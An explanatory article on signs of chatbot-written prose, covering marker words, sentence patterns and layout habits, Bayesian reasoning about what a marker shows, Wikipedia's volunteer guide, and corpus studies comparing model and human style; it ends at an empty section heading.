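# Signs of AI writing: which phrases and rhythms mark chatbot text, and when people produce them too

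## What would make a phrase evidence that a machine wrote a text?

Signs of AI writing, or markers, are words, sentence patterns, punctuation habits and page layouts that readers treat as clues that a chatbot wrote a text. Familiar English examples include the verb "delve", the em dash (the long dash that sets off a phrase) and sentences built like "it's not just X, it's Y". Readers began sharing markers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they now apply them to student essays, scientific papers, parliamentary speeches and dating profiles. Some markers reflect a measurable difference between chatbot and human prose. It is harder to judge what a marker in a particular essay shows, because that depends on facts outside the essay, such as how often people write the same thing unaided.

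### Language models

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that computes how probable each possible next word is after a given string of words. It picks a word, adds it to the string and repeats until the reply is complete. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers adjust the program on an enormous body of text until it predicts the next word well, which produces a base model. In post-training, they tune the base model to give good answers, for example by using sets of questions with ideal replies or a second model that grades each reply.

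For *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of existing texts to compare the continuations with the originals. Base models continued the text. Tuned models tended to treat the passage as a task and would summarise or rate it unless told to continue. Nearly all the chatbot prose that the public reads comes from tuned models, and post-training is one source of its style.

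### Three claims in one remark

Someone who calls a phrase "AI writing" may be making any of three claims. The frequency claim is that models use the phrase more often than people do, which anyone can test by counting it in comparable collections of model and human text. The authorship claim is that the phrase shows who wrote a particular text. The origin claim is that the phrase began with machines, and a single older human example refutes it.

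*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), reports that models use the em dash far more than people typically do. It also reports that among web pages published since ChatGPT's release, the mark has become about twice as frequent since 2023. But journalists and academics used the dash heavily long before chatbots, and models picked it up from their prose. Bestvater and colleagues warn that em dashes alone do not show that a chatbot wrote a given piece.

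Even if models write a phrase four times as often as people do, a text containing it isn't necessarily more likely to be a model's than a person's. That also depends on what share of the texts being judged came from models. People mostly overlook this when they infer authorship from frequency.

### From a frequency to a probability

A reader judging whether a machine wrote a single text needs the likelihood ratio, which is the share of machine texts that show a pattern divided by the share of human texts that show it. It is easy to confuse with the rate ratio, which bears on the frequency claim. The rate ratio is how often models use the pattern divided by how often people use it in comparable texts, usually counted per thousand words.

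The rate ratio and the likelihood ratio can differ a great deal. If a model's long business reports contain the word "crucial" five times on average and human reports contain it once, the rate ratio is five. But if nearly every long report of either kind contains the word at least once, its presence has a likelihood ratio close to one, and a reader who spots it learns almost nothing about whether a machine wrote the report. The two ways of counting also give different figures on real data. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, examined the Discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints (papers posted before peer review). From the years before ChatGPT to the years after, the share of sections with at least one em dash rose 2.7-fold, while the number of dashes, adjusted for length, rose 3.3-fold.

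Either ratio holds only for the texts it was calculated from. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) reports that many proposed markers depend strongly on the particular model or the kind of text. A ratio from student essays may therefore be worthless for press releases.

Bayes' theorem connects the likelihood ratio to a reader's belief. In terms of odds it is short:

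final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The rule has long been used in disputes over authorship. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, applied it to the *Federalist* papers, essays from the 1780s defending the proposed United States constitution. Historians disagreed over whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. One of the paper's teaching examples uses the word "also". Suppose that Hamilton wrote it once in every 4,000 words and Madison once in every 2,000, and that a disputed paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. That count is about ten times as probable if Madison wrote the paper as if Hamilton did. A reader with no prior opinion should therefore favour Madison at about ten to one. A historian who was already sure of Hamilton, at 999 to 1, should still favour Hamilton at about 100 to 1. In forensic science, as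 *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) explains, the expert estimates the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury sets the initial odds from the other evidence in the case.

For chatbot markers, the initial odds come from the base rate, the proportion of machine texts among texts of the kind in question. A hypothetical marker that appears in 40% of machine texts and 10% of human texts has a likelihood ratio of 4. If machines wrote 300 of 1,000 texts, the marker would appear in 120 machine texts and 70 human ones, so the chance that a marked text is a machine's would be 120 out of 190, or about 63%. The table varies the other assumptions and keeps the marker's rate in machine texts at 40%.

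| Machine texts per 1,000 | Human texts with the marker | Marked machine texts | Marked human texts | Chance that a marked text is a machine's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| 50 | 10% | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| 300 | 25% | 120 | 175 | 41% |

In the second row, the marker is as characteristic of machines as before, but five out of six texts containing it are human because people wrote nearly all the texts. In the third row, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.6 because people have taken up the marker, although machines use it as often as before. A missing marker is weak evidence too. On the first row's assumptions, a text without it still has a 22% chance of being machine-written, down from 30%.

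Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, does the same calculation for a detector, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. His hypothetical detector catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 19. If 1% of essays are AI-generated, only about 16% of the flagged essays are, but if half are, 95% of the flagged essays are. Certainty would require a text that no human could have produced, and Schnell thinks it is audacious to claim that about ordinary prose.

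Readers seldom know the base rate, but there are now estimates for the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, ranging from 11.6% on the best-connected sites to 27.5% on the least connected. If a page contained the invented marker, the chance that it had such text would rise to about 34% on the best-connected sites and 60% on the least connected. In a Pew study, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov addresses and in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. The marker would raise those chances to about 4% and at least two in three. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the Pew figures are raw flags from one detector on English pages, whereas Visokay and colleagues covered all languages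 and corrected for detector errors.

Real likelihood ratios are harder to find, but Czuma offers something close to one. Among preprints from 2025, 32.1% of those that declared help from generative AI had an em dash in the Discussion, against 19.9% of the rest, a ratio of 1.6. Only 3.6% of that year's preprints declared such help, so finding a dash raises the chance that a preprint is one of them to somewhat under 6%. The comparison is unreliable because declaring is voluntary, and some of the rest surely used a chatbot without declaring it. Measured against preprints from before ChatGPT, about 4% of which had a dash, the ratio would be above 7. The right ratio for the dash probably lies somewhere between the two, but these data aren't enough to determine it.

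### Several markers at once

Several markers in a text are stronger evidence than one. If two markers each have a likelihood ratio of 4 and occur independently, their combined ratio is 16. When 30% of texts are machine-written, a text with one of these markers has a 63% chance of being machine-written, and a text with both has an 87% chance. Mosteller and Wallace combined evidence in this way from 30 words, mostly ordinary ones such as "upon", "by" and "there". No single word was enough to identify the author of a paper, but together they gave odds of at least 80 to 1 for Madison on each of the twelve disputed Federalist papers, even after the statisticians had lowered their odds.

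The multiplication is valid only if the markers are independent within each group. Human texts with the first marker must be no more likely than other human texts to have the second, and the same must hold for machine texts. Stylistic features are seldom independent. Milička and colleagues follow a tradition in linguistics that treats features as bundles. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in fiction and rare in legal contracts, because both are used to tell stories. Chatbot markers presumably come in bundles too, so a person who likes formal, polished report prose is likely to use several of them in the same text.

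To continue with invented numbers, suppose that among texts which already show the first marker, the second appears in 80% of the machine texts and 50% of the human ones. The second marker then contributes a ratio of 1.6. The pair has a ratio of 6.4, where multiplying the markers' separate ratios would have given 16, and the chance that a machine wrote the text comes to 73%. If the second marker always accompanied the first, it would add nothing and the chance would stay at 63%. Mosteller and Wallace checked their words for this problem and suggested deflating the odds by about 9%. That is a small correction, but they had chosen words with little connection to topic or to one another. Readers who collect signs of AI writing look for things that sound alike, so a checklist of ten signs may hold only two or three independent pieces of evidence.

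### How a marker gets into a text that a person worked on

A person may have written that way for years out of habit. Alex Mahadevan, a journalist who runs a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, calls himself an "em dash apologist" in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. He now worries each time he uses a dash that readers will suspect a chatbot.

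People can absorb chatbot wording without intending to. The Reuters Institute article describes research led by Hiromu Yakura, which found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became more common in conversational podcasts and academic YouTube talks after ChatGPT's release. Unscripted speech is useful evidence because a chatbot is unlikely to have composed it. In the same article, computational linguist Tom Juzek cautions that causes are very hard to prove in this area and that ordinary language change might explain some of the rise.

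Third, a person may imitate chatbot style on purpose, as a joke or to deceive. A human-written parody may contain more markers than any real chatbot reply.

Finally, a machine may have drafted or edited the person's words. According to Chatterji and colleagues, about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplies. Human editors leave traces too. While preparing a book edition of the *Federalist*, Hamilton inserted "whilst", a word that points to Madison, into one of the disputed papers. The book edition also dropped an "upon", a favourite word of Hamilton's, from another paper. Mosteller and Wallace calculated that this one deletion shifted the odds by a factor of about 16 in Madison's favour.

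Old habit, absorption and imitation all raise the share of human texts that show a marker, which lowers the marker's likelihood ratio. Users can also keep markers out of machine text. Czuma points out that a paper with no em dashes may be entirely machine-written, if the user told the model to avoid them or deleted them afterwards.

### What counts as machine-written

The calculations above treat every text as written either by a person or by a machine, but many texts fit neither category. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition of what detectors are supposed to detect. One survey they quote counts any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which includes a human essay after a grammar check. Another counts only content that a model generated.

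Schnell lists cases that fall between human and machine writing. One writer asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a finished essay. Another accepts a machine's outline but writes every sentence. Another supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and rewrites each paragraph. His own article is another such case. A chatbot proposed early structures and wrote parts of early drafts, he rewrote most sections, and a second model then polished some of the rewritten ones. A declaration that "AI was used" would be true of all these texts, but readers would learn very little from it, as Xexéo (2026) complains in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*. The developers of some detection tools have responded by adding categories. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) mentions tools with four, including machine text made to look human and human text polished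 by a model.

The definition of a machine-written text affects the calculation. Visokay and colleagues count pages that a model generated or revised, and a stricter rule, such as requiring that a model supplied most of the words, would lower their 24%. It would also change the share of "machine texts" that show a given marker, because machine editing and machine generation leave different traces, as Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) report in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. A likelihood ratio therefore means little unless the definition is stated.

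Accusers usually go further than this. Schnell notes that getting from a marker to misconduct takes four inferences: that the text resembles machine prose, that it came from a machine, that this person used one, and that doing so broke a rule. Each inference needs its own evidence, and the last depends on the rule. As *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) observes, proof that a model drafted most of a text would be decisive in a closed-book exam but next to meaningless for a marketing brochure.

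## Which words, rhythms and layouts do readers take as signs of a chatbot?

Web guides to spotting AI writing list much the same signs. *10 Signs of AI Writing That 99% of People Miss*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, summarizes them as em dashes before a punchline, items in groups of three, the formula "it's not just X, but also Y", and words like "delve" and "tapestry". The fullest list is English Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, where volunteer editors have gathered dozens of signs with examples. Journalists, universities and programmers have borrowed from it.

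### Who compiled the Wikipedia guide, and from what

The compilers belong to WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group that looks for machine-written passages in the encyclopedia and corrects or removes them. It formed after several editors noticed a lot of unnatural writing, as 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* reports. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder who is a doctoral student in artificial intelligence in Rennes, gave more detail in an interview with IEEE Spectrum. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the interview, reports that editors chatting online in December 2023 found they had all come across strange articles with the same tics. The articles contained phrases such as "stands as a testament" and "rich cultural heritage", and ended with a conclusion, as a school essay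 would.

The volunteers have since drawn on articles, drafts and discussion pages. In 2025 they said their catalogue of patterns came from "many thousands of instances" of AI-generated text (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Most entries list words to watch for and include some dated extracts. Some extracts contain an invented reference, or a message meant for the chatbot's user, which shows that they came from a chatbot. For others, the volunteers seem to have had only the style to go on. The guide is therefore better evidence of what experienced readers find suspicious than of what machines wrote, although the volunteers also cite studies that counted words in model output.

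Wikipedia's volunteers attach several warnings to their page. It is advice that the wider Wikipedia community has not reviewed as policy. It describes habits without forbidding any, and the 2025 version included a reassurance that people could keep using em dashes. People, including Wikipedia's own editors, produce the same patterns. Some signs, especially in punctuation and formatting, may not indicate AI writing on other sites. The volunteers also leave out the stock features of chatbot fiction, such as whispering woods and characters called Elara Voss, because these are of little use to an encyclopedia. The Decoder notes that the volunteers recommend looking for a combination of signs.

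Their last warning is that the signs only point to a problem. An editor who deletes the bold type and the word "pivotal" from a suspect article makes it harder to recognise but leaves in any false statements, which worry the volunteers more. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) gives the example of an AI-written passage that someone added to an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cites German and French sources that exist but are off topic, and the French one is about a different creature.

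### Words

Most of the suspect words are ordinary English, and readers object to a particular use of them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Marker | Example | What it does in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| delve | "This article delves into the history of salt." | Makes a summary sound like a deep investigation |
| tapestry | "a rich tapestry of cultures" | Praises a mixture without naming its parts |
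| testament | "The bridge stands as a testament to local skill." | Turns a fact into a compliment |
| underscore | "The delay underscores the need for reform." | Presents the writer's opinion as something the fact shows |
| landscape | "the evolving media landscape" | Refers loosely to a whole field |
| load-bearing | "the load-bearing assumption" | Marks the part on which everything else depends |
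| seam | "the seam between the two teams" | Names the boundary where two things meet |
| genuinely | "a genuinely hard question" | Adds emphasis to an adjective that could stand alone |
| the shape of | "the shape of the problem" | Refers to a problem's general character without describing it |

The first five are in Wikipedia's guide. The guide sorts its vocabulary by period, because the words typical of OpenAI's models changed with each generation. For GPT-4, from 2023 to mid-2024, it lists 19 items, including "delve", "tapestry", "intricate" and "meticulous". For GPT-4o, up to mid-2025, it lists 12, including "align with" and "fostering". For GPT-5, only four general words remain: "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing".

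The volunteers regard one or two such words as a possible coincidence but a dense cluster as one of the strongest signs. A passage on food added to the article on Somali people in 2025 uses "tapestry" three times, along with "intricate", "vibrant", "showcasing", "enduring testament" and "pivotal role". The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) compares the mistake of treating a single word as proof to attributing a text to Jane Austen because it contains "imprudence". Context matters too, because "underscore" can also mean a typed line or a piece of incidental music.

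The words readers have come to suspect more recently sound more technical. In June 2026 a reader commenting on a post by Benn, a newsletter writer, hoped never to hear "load-bearing", "substrate" or "clobbered" (programmers' slang for accidentally overwritten) again. A load-bearing wall holds up the floors above it, and software engineers have written of "seams" in programs for some twenty years. Researchers at Graphite, a marketing agency, have searched the output of recent models for other possible signs. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) points to comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" and heavy use of intensifiers. InternetUA's *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026) lists others from the company's research, including "dependable", "another dimension" and "why X matters".

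### Sentence patterns

Sentence patterns can appear in any text, even one that contains none of the famous words. The most notorious is negative parallelism, which raises one description in order to replace or outdo it with another. It can take one sentence ("The library is not just a building but a meeting place") or two ("This isn't a library. It's a meeting place."). Wikipedia's editors observe that such sentences seem to correct a misunderstanding, and they grate when nobody held the mistaken view. One of the editors' extracts describes a self-portrait by the artist Yayoi Kusama as "not a mirror but a portal".

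A related pattern is a string of denials, as in "no fluff, no filler, no jargon". The programmer Simon Willison became so tired of it that he had a model, Claude Fable 5, write a program that highlights ten clichés of chatbot prose. Some of the phrases in *LLM cliché highlighter* (Willison, 2026) come from Wikipedia's guide.

The rule of three is the habit of listing words or short phrases in threes, as in "The festival brings energy, creativity and pride to the town." Three items sound complete, and according to the guide, chatbots use them to make a thin analysis look thorough. Removing any one of the nouns in the festival sentence would change its meaning very little.

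A trailing participial clause is an "-ing" phrase at the end of a sentence, as in "The station opened in 1932, marking a new era for the region." The main clause gives a fact, and the "-ing" phrase adds an interpretation without a source or argument to support it. Wikipedia's rules require sources for such judgements, so its editors are especially alert to this pattern. One of their extracts, from 2023, gives a census figure of about 56,998 people for the Algerian town of Douera, then adds "creating a lively community within its borders".

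Readers also notice when a text replaces "is" and "has" with other verbs. A gallery "serves as" an exhibition space, a hotel "boasts" a pool and a building "features" four rooms. These verbs make a plain description sound like an achievement. According to the guide, the change often appears when someone asks a chatbot to polish existing sentences, in which case a person wrote the rest of the sentence.

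A chatbot may also avoid repeating a noun. In a passage about Marie Curie, it might call her "the physicist", then "the pioneering scientist" and then "the Nobel laureate", which may briefly confuse a reader about how many people are involved. The editors warn that people who learned English as a second language may do the same, since Italian schools, for example, often teach pupils to avoid repetition.

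### Rhythm and endings

Complaints about rhythm are vaguer. The Philosophics blog post *100% Human Content* criticizes chatbot text for sentences that are mostly between 15 and 25 words long and paragraphs that are strikingly regular in length. Each sentence then makes one medium-sized point, and the reader gets few cues about which point matters most.

Other readers object to sentences that are too short and dramatic. The Business Investor's popular list *The 15 New Giveaway Signs Of AI-Generated Content* (February 2026) includes "Here's the kicker", "The best part?" and "Honestly?". These openers promise a revelation but, according to the list, usually introduce standard advice. Willison's tool looks for similar phrases, including "sit with that" and "you already know". A text can therefore look artificial because its rhythm never varies or because it keeps stopping for effect, so a writer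 who breaks up long sentences to fix the first problem may create the second.

Readers pay particular attention to endings. Earlier chatbots often closed a section with "In summary" or "Overall" and then repeated its main idea. Wikipedia's volunteers kept finding a formulaic final paragraph that begins with "Despite its...", mentions some challenges and ends on a hopeful note. A 2024 addition to the article on Korattur, a neighbourhood in Chennai, India, acknowledges typical urban problems and then claims that the place "continues to thrive". Readers are also suspicious of a short, quotable last line, such as "And that changes everything", which sounds like a conclusion but adds no information.

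### Punctuation and layout

An em dash can delay the end of a sentence: "The plan had one flaw — nobody had asked the tenants." The guide's compilers think that chatbots use em dashes where people would more often use a comma, a colon or brackets, and that this makes the text resemble sales copy. They see this habit more on discussion pages than in articles.

Layout can also suggest a chatbot. A reply may have scattered bold type, capitals on every main word of a heading and a list where a paragraph would do. Each list item typically opens with a bold label and a colon, as in "Affordability: The scheme keeps costs low." The label helps readers who skim, but the text after it often repeats it. Chatbots have also put emoji in front of headings. One message on Wikipedia had a brain emoji beside "Cognitive Dissonance Pattern" and a flashing siren beside "Underlying Motivation". The volunteers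 say that emoji headings are rarer now.

Some layout signs depend on where the text appears. Chatbots mark bold type and headings with Markdown, a code of asterisks and hash signs that the chatbot's app turns into formatting. Wikipedia uses a different code, so when someone pastes a reply there, the asterisks may stay visible. On Reddit or GitHub, where people type Markdown themselves, the same asterisks are normal. Curly quotation marks are also ambiguous. ChatGPT typically produces them, but Microsoft Word also inserts them automatically. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini typically don't produce them.

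### Inflated importance, promotion and vague authority

Wikipedia's editors list several markers in a text's content, starting with inflated significance, which presents a minor fact as part of a grand story. One addition to Wikipedia calls the 1989 founding of Catalonia's statistical office "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Another presents a Spanish change to the spelling of the Philippine town of Bacnotan's name as proof of the community's enduring resistance. Articles on animals and plants similarly include generic remarks on ecosystems and conservation, even when nobody has studied the species' status.

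Promotional tone is a related sign. Towns are "nestled" in "breathtaking" regions, and companies show a "commitment to" something. According to the guide, a chatbot may write like a travel brochure even when the user asks for an encyclopedic style, though plenty of people write advertisements too, and newer models flatter their subjects more subtly.

Vague attribution credits an opinion to "experts", "observers" or "industry reports" without naming anyone. In one extract, China's Haolai River is "of interest to researchers and conservationists", none of whom are named. A related habit is listing the newspapers that have mentioned a person instead of describing what they reported. Since about 2024, Wikipedia's editors have also often come across the claim that a person or business maintains an "active social media presence", which used to be uncommon there.

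These habits all replace specific details with more general descriptions. The volunteers illustrate this with an imaginary engineer who should be described as the inventor of the first train-coupling device. The text instead calls him "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is grander but would fit hundreds of other people.

### Leftovers from the chat

The clearest signs are remarks that belong in a conversation. "Great question!", "Certainly!" and "I hope this helps" make sense as replies to a user, but an article has no user to reply to. One Wikipedia article contained a sentence beginning "As of my last knowledge update in January 2022", which refers to the date when a model's training data ended. Newer chatbots can search the web, and when a search finds nothing, they may write that the details "are not widely documented" or that a person "keeps a low profile". Wikipedia's volunteers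 regard such statements as guesses.

Some users forget to fill in the blanks in the chatbot's text. A 2024 message on the discussion page for the spaghetti article still contained a bracketed instruction to describe the section that needed editing. Others paste in codes that the chatbot's app would have turned into links, or web addresses with a tag that names ChatGPT as the source of the visit. The list also includes invented references and ISBNs that fail the standard arithmetic check.

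Leftovers differ from the other markers because they are traces of copying. A person who likes the word "tapestry" may use it in any essay, but has little reason to type a model's training date into an encyclopedia. Wikipedia allows administrators to delete some machine-written pages without a discussion, and the rule lists only the most objective signs. Stylistic signs alone are not enough to justify such a deletion. 林 points out that a high score from an AI detector is not enough either.

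### Signs that Wikipedia's editors reject

The guide also has a list of popular signs that its compilers consider useless:

- Perfect grammar, because many people write well, some of them professionally.
- Formal or academic prose, because chatbots favour certain long words and the suspicion should not extend to all of them.
- "Robotic" prose, because chatbot text is by default positive and wordy, and people who seldom read it may not find it robotic at all.
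- Linking words such as "consequently", because schools teach them and style guides accept them.
- Greetings and sign-offs on a discussion page, because newcomers may take the page for email.
- Missing sources, because more than 570,000 Wikipedia articles carry a request for citations and most of them are older than chatbots.

The compilers include this list because a false accusation can drive a new editor away.

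### The order in which the suspects became famous

Readers first noticed words, then punctuation and sentence patterns, and then phrases used by newer models. A marker can become famous well after models start using it. ChatGPT was already overusing "delve" in 2023, but the word became the best-known sign of chatbot text in 2024. *ai writing markers*, a table on the AI platform Hugging Face, still labels it "the canonical tell".

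Lebleu recalls that in 2025 the clues on Wikipedia became more structural, with too many groups of three and negative parallelisms. The em dash became notorious the same year, and OpenAI tried to make GPT-5.1 use fewer of them. The guide reached a wide audience that August. *How to disguise your AI writing* (Smith, 2025) recommended it to people who wanted to spot AI prose and to people who wanted to hide their own. By November, the University of Calgary (2025) was sharing some of its phrases with students and telling them that many people use these phrases without AI.

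By 2026 the business press was looking for these signs too. Barron's searched the filings of America's 500 largest companies for "it's not X, it's Y" and found 50 cases in 2023 and more than 200 in 2025, according to the newsletter writer Ruben.

| When | Suspects that became prominent | Who pointed to them |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "stands as a testament", "rich cultural heritage", concluding sections | Wikipedia editors, according to Le Fil IA |
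| 2024 | "delve", "tapestry" | Readers in general |
| 2025 | Em dash, negative parallelism, rule of three | Wikipedia editors and the press |
| February 2026 | "Here's the kicker", "The best part?", "Honestly?" | The Business Investor |
| June and July 2026 | "load-bearing", "substrate", "no X, no Y" | Readers of Benn, and Willison |
| September and October 2026 | "less X, more Y", "another dimension", "why X matters" | Druck and InternetUA |

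The dates are approximate and show when people were discussing a marker. Models may have used it earlier and may since have dropped it.

### How an old pattern comes to sound like ChatGPT

Most of these patterns are far older than chatbots. "Not X, it is Y" is a form of what classical rhetoric called epanorthosis, in which speakers correct themselves for effect. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) gives a modern example: "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." A reader today may take those two sentences as a sign of a chatbot.

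Linguists call this kind of change enregisterment. Asif Agha introduced the term in a 2003 paper, *The Social Life of Cultural Value*, for the process by which people come to recognise a set of language features as the speech of a certain kind of person. His case was Received Pronunciation, the "posh" British accent. *Sounds Like a Machine* (Linguist in the Wild, 2026) describes how railways, boarding schools, novels, newspapers and centuries of remarks about how different people talked helped give the accent its prestige, though it was not a superior way of speaking.

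Johnstone, Andrus and Danielson studied a second example in 2006, the speech of Pittsburgh, where some people say "yinz" for the plural "you", or "the car needs washed". Listeners once heard these forms mainly as signs of social class. Later, people noticed that the forms belonged together, printed them on T-shirts and began to use them to show they were from the city.

On this account, chatbot style is going through the same process. Readers kept seeing certain patterns in chatbot replies and learned to associate the two. Then they began to discuss the association in lists, jokes and accusations, where people who had rarely used a chatbot could learn it too. The account rests on analogy, since the blog post has no measurements of when or how readers learned the link. But it fits the history of the Wikipedia guide, which started with a few editors comparing notes and ended up in advice to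 students.

Enough talk about the em dash as a sign of AI can lead readers to see it as one, whether or not it shows who wrote a particular text. Linguists call this kind of learned association enregisterment.

People can now imitate chatbot style on purpose. In August 2026, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro opened her article *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* with a paragraph she had written herself to sound like a chatbot, ending "It's not a fad. It's an undeniable revolution." She then asked readers whether it seemed AI-generated. The imitation works only on readers who already know the style. She writes that no single feature gives AI writing away, but that there are patterns (Rodriguez Louro, 2026).

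Some readers find the style fake, while others find it confident and polished, particularly in corporate settings. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis from Amsterdam, discusses reports that some people avoid words they think will make them sound like a machine. An essayist for the investment firm a16z wanted to call a detector's social role "load-bearing" and then remarked that "we can't use those words anymore".

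## Do models really use these patterns more than people do?

Readers drew up their lists of signs mostly from impressions. Counting can test those impressions, but only if the human and machine texts are of the same kind and on the same subjects. Encyclopedia articles, for example, contain more long nouns than text messages do, whoever writes them. Researchers also have to decide which people to compare the models with, and for some markers that choice determines whether models use them more than people do.

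### Continuations of 12,000 human texts

The most detailed comparison of grammar, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024), started from 12,000 English texts drawn from academic papers, news, fiction, transcribed speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text, gave the first to a model, and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the result with the second passage, so each machine text had a human counterpart with the same subject, genre and opening. They removed every text for which a model had refused or written too little, which left 8,290.

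The study tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each before and after post-training. Newer models have superseded all six, so the rates below describe the chatbots of 2024.

Reinhart and colleagues measured style with a list of 67 features that the linguist Douglas Biber compiled in the 1980s to compare speech with writing. They used 66 of them, including pronouns, verb tenses, contractions, hedges, several kinds of clause and average word length. Software labels each word's grammatical role and calculates how often each feature occurs. Few of the features depend on a text's subject, so the same list works for a recipe and a court report.

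| Feature | Invented example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Smiling at the crowd*, she sat down." | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he lied* surprised nobody." | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation | "the *expansion* of the port" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "*pride and energy*" | 1.9 times |
| Passive that names no agent | "The road *was closed*." | About half |

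All the post-trained models used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations at roughly one and a half to two times. GPT-4o, for example, used two participial clauses in one sentence about a wrestling match: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The base versions of Llama stayed close to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human rates than smaller ones.

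The gaps were also fairly consistent from text to text. For participial clauses, the average gap between GPT-4o and the human author was 1.38 times its standard deviation. If the gaps follow a bell curve, GPT-4o used more of these clauses than the person in about nine out of ten pairs. The figure for nominalisations is nearly the same.

The differences in vocabulary were far larger. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, "intricate" 119 times and "underscore" 107 times. "Camaraderie", which seldom appears on lists of signs, had the highest ratio, at 162. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages. If it usually appears only once in a passage, about one human passage in 700 would contain it, so its likelihood ratio was also very high. Reinhart and colleagues point out that people use such words too, mainly in fiction. GPT-4o also used them in news and academic prose.

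Some patterns differed between models. GPT-4o used more words like "barely" and "nearly" than people did, while every version of Llama used fewer. What the researchers had learned also worked much less well on scientific abstracts by the older GPT-3.5, so the exact rates probably do not carry over to every model and genre.

### Student reports and newer models

Two of the same researchers later helped apply Biber's list to newer models. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) compared three collections of writing. The first was 1,619 data analysis reports that students wrote between 2021 and 2025 for an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University. The second was 278 applied statistics articles that experts wrote before ChatGPT. The third was academic prose by GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

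The machine texts had longer words and more participles, nominalisations and adjectives than both the students' reports from 2021 and 2022 and the experts' texts. The comparison with the experts is more informative, because the models had been continuing published papers from many fields, and a first-year report would differ from those anyway. The experts used "be" as a main verb, as in "the distribution is skewed", more often than the models did. This supports the complaint of Wikipedia's editors that chatbots replace "is" with grander verbs.

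The assignment and its four datasets stayed the same throughout, so the reports also show how student prose changed. Between 2021–2022 and 2024–2025, the rate of present participles rose by 0.93 standard deviations and the average word length by 0.89. Students used "be" as a main verb less often, which moved them away from the experts on that measure. "Enhance" went from 14 uses to 122, and "underscore" from none to 35, often in phrases like "underscores the complexity of". These changes could reflect students pasting in chatbot text, picking up its habits, or both.

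### Whether models drift in the same direction

An overall style is hard to see in 66 separate rates, so Biber grouped features that tend to occur together into six dimensions, one of which measures how narrative a text is. In 2025, Milička and colleagues built a benchmark on these dimensions and tested 16 models on it in English and Czech. Because a person's style changes within a text, they measured how much the human texts varied between their first and second halves, and scored each model's deviation against that variation.

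In English, most models deviated from the human originals in the same directions. Their texts were more informational and less conversational. They also referred to things more explicitly, where the human authors relied on the situation with words such as "here" and "yesterday". This fits what Reinhart and colleagues found, because Biber's scheme counts nominalisations and paired phrases as signs of explicit reference. The models' prose was also less abstract, which is consistent with those findings because Biber's measure of abstraction depends heavily on passives, and GPT-4o used fewer of them than people did. The models matched the originals fairly closely in how much a text told a story.

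The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human authors, with texts about as similar to the originals as the two halves of a human text are to each other. Instructions also mattered. GPT-3.5 was among the least human-like models in English when given the long set of standing instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023. All the models were further from human style in Czech, where even the best was about as far off as the worst were in English. Most of the other counts described here come from English, so they may understate how distinctive chatbot prose is in other languages.

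Chatbots do not all sound alike, even though they share a drift. The linguist Karolina Rudnicka, whose work the Reuters Institute article describes, compared texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini and found that they differed the way texts by two separate authors would. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) similarly reports that reviews written by six models fell into distinct groups by model.

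### Four chatbots and The Economist

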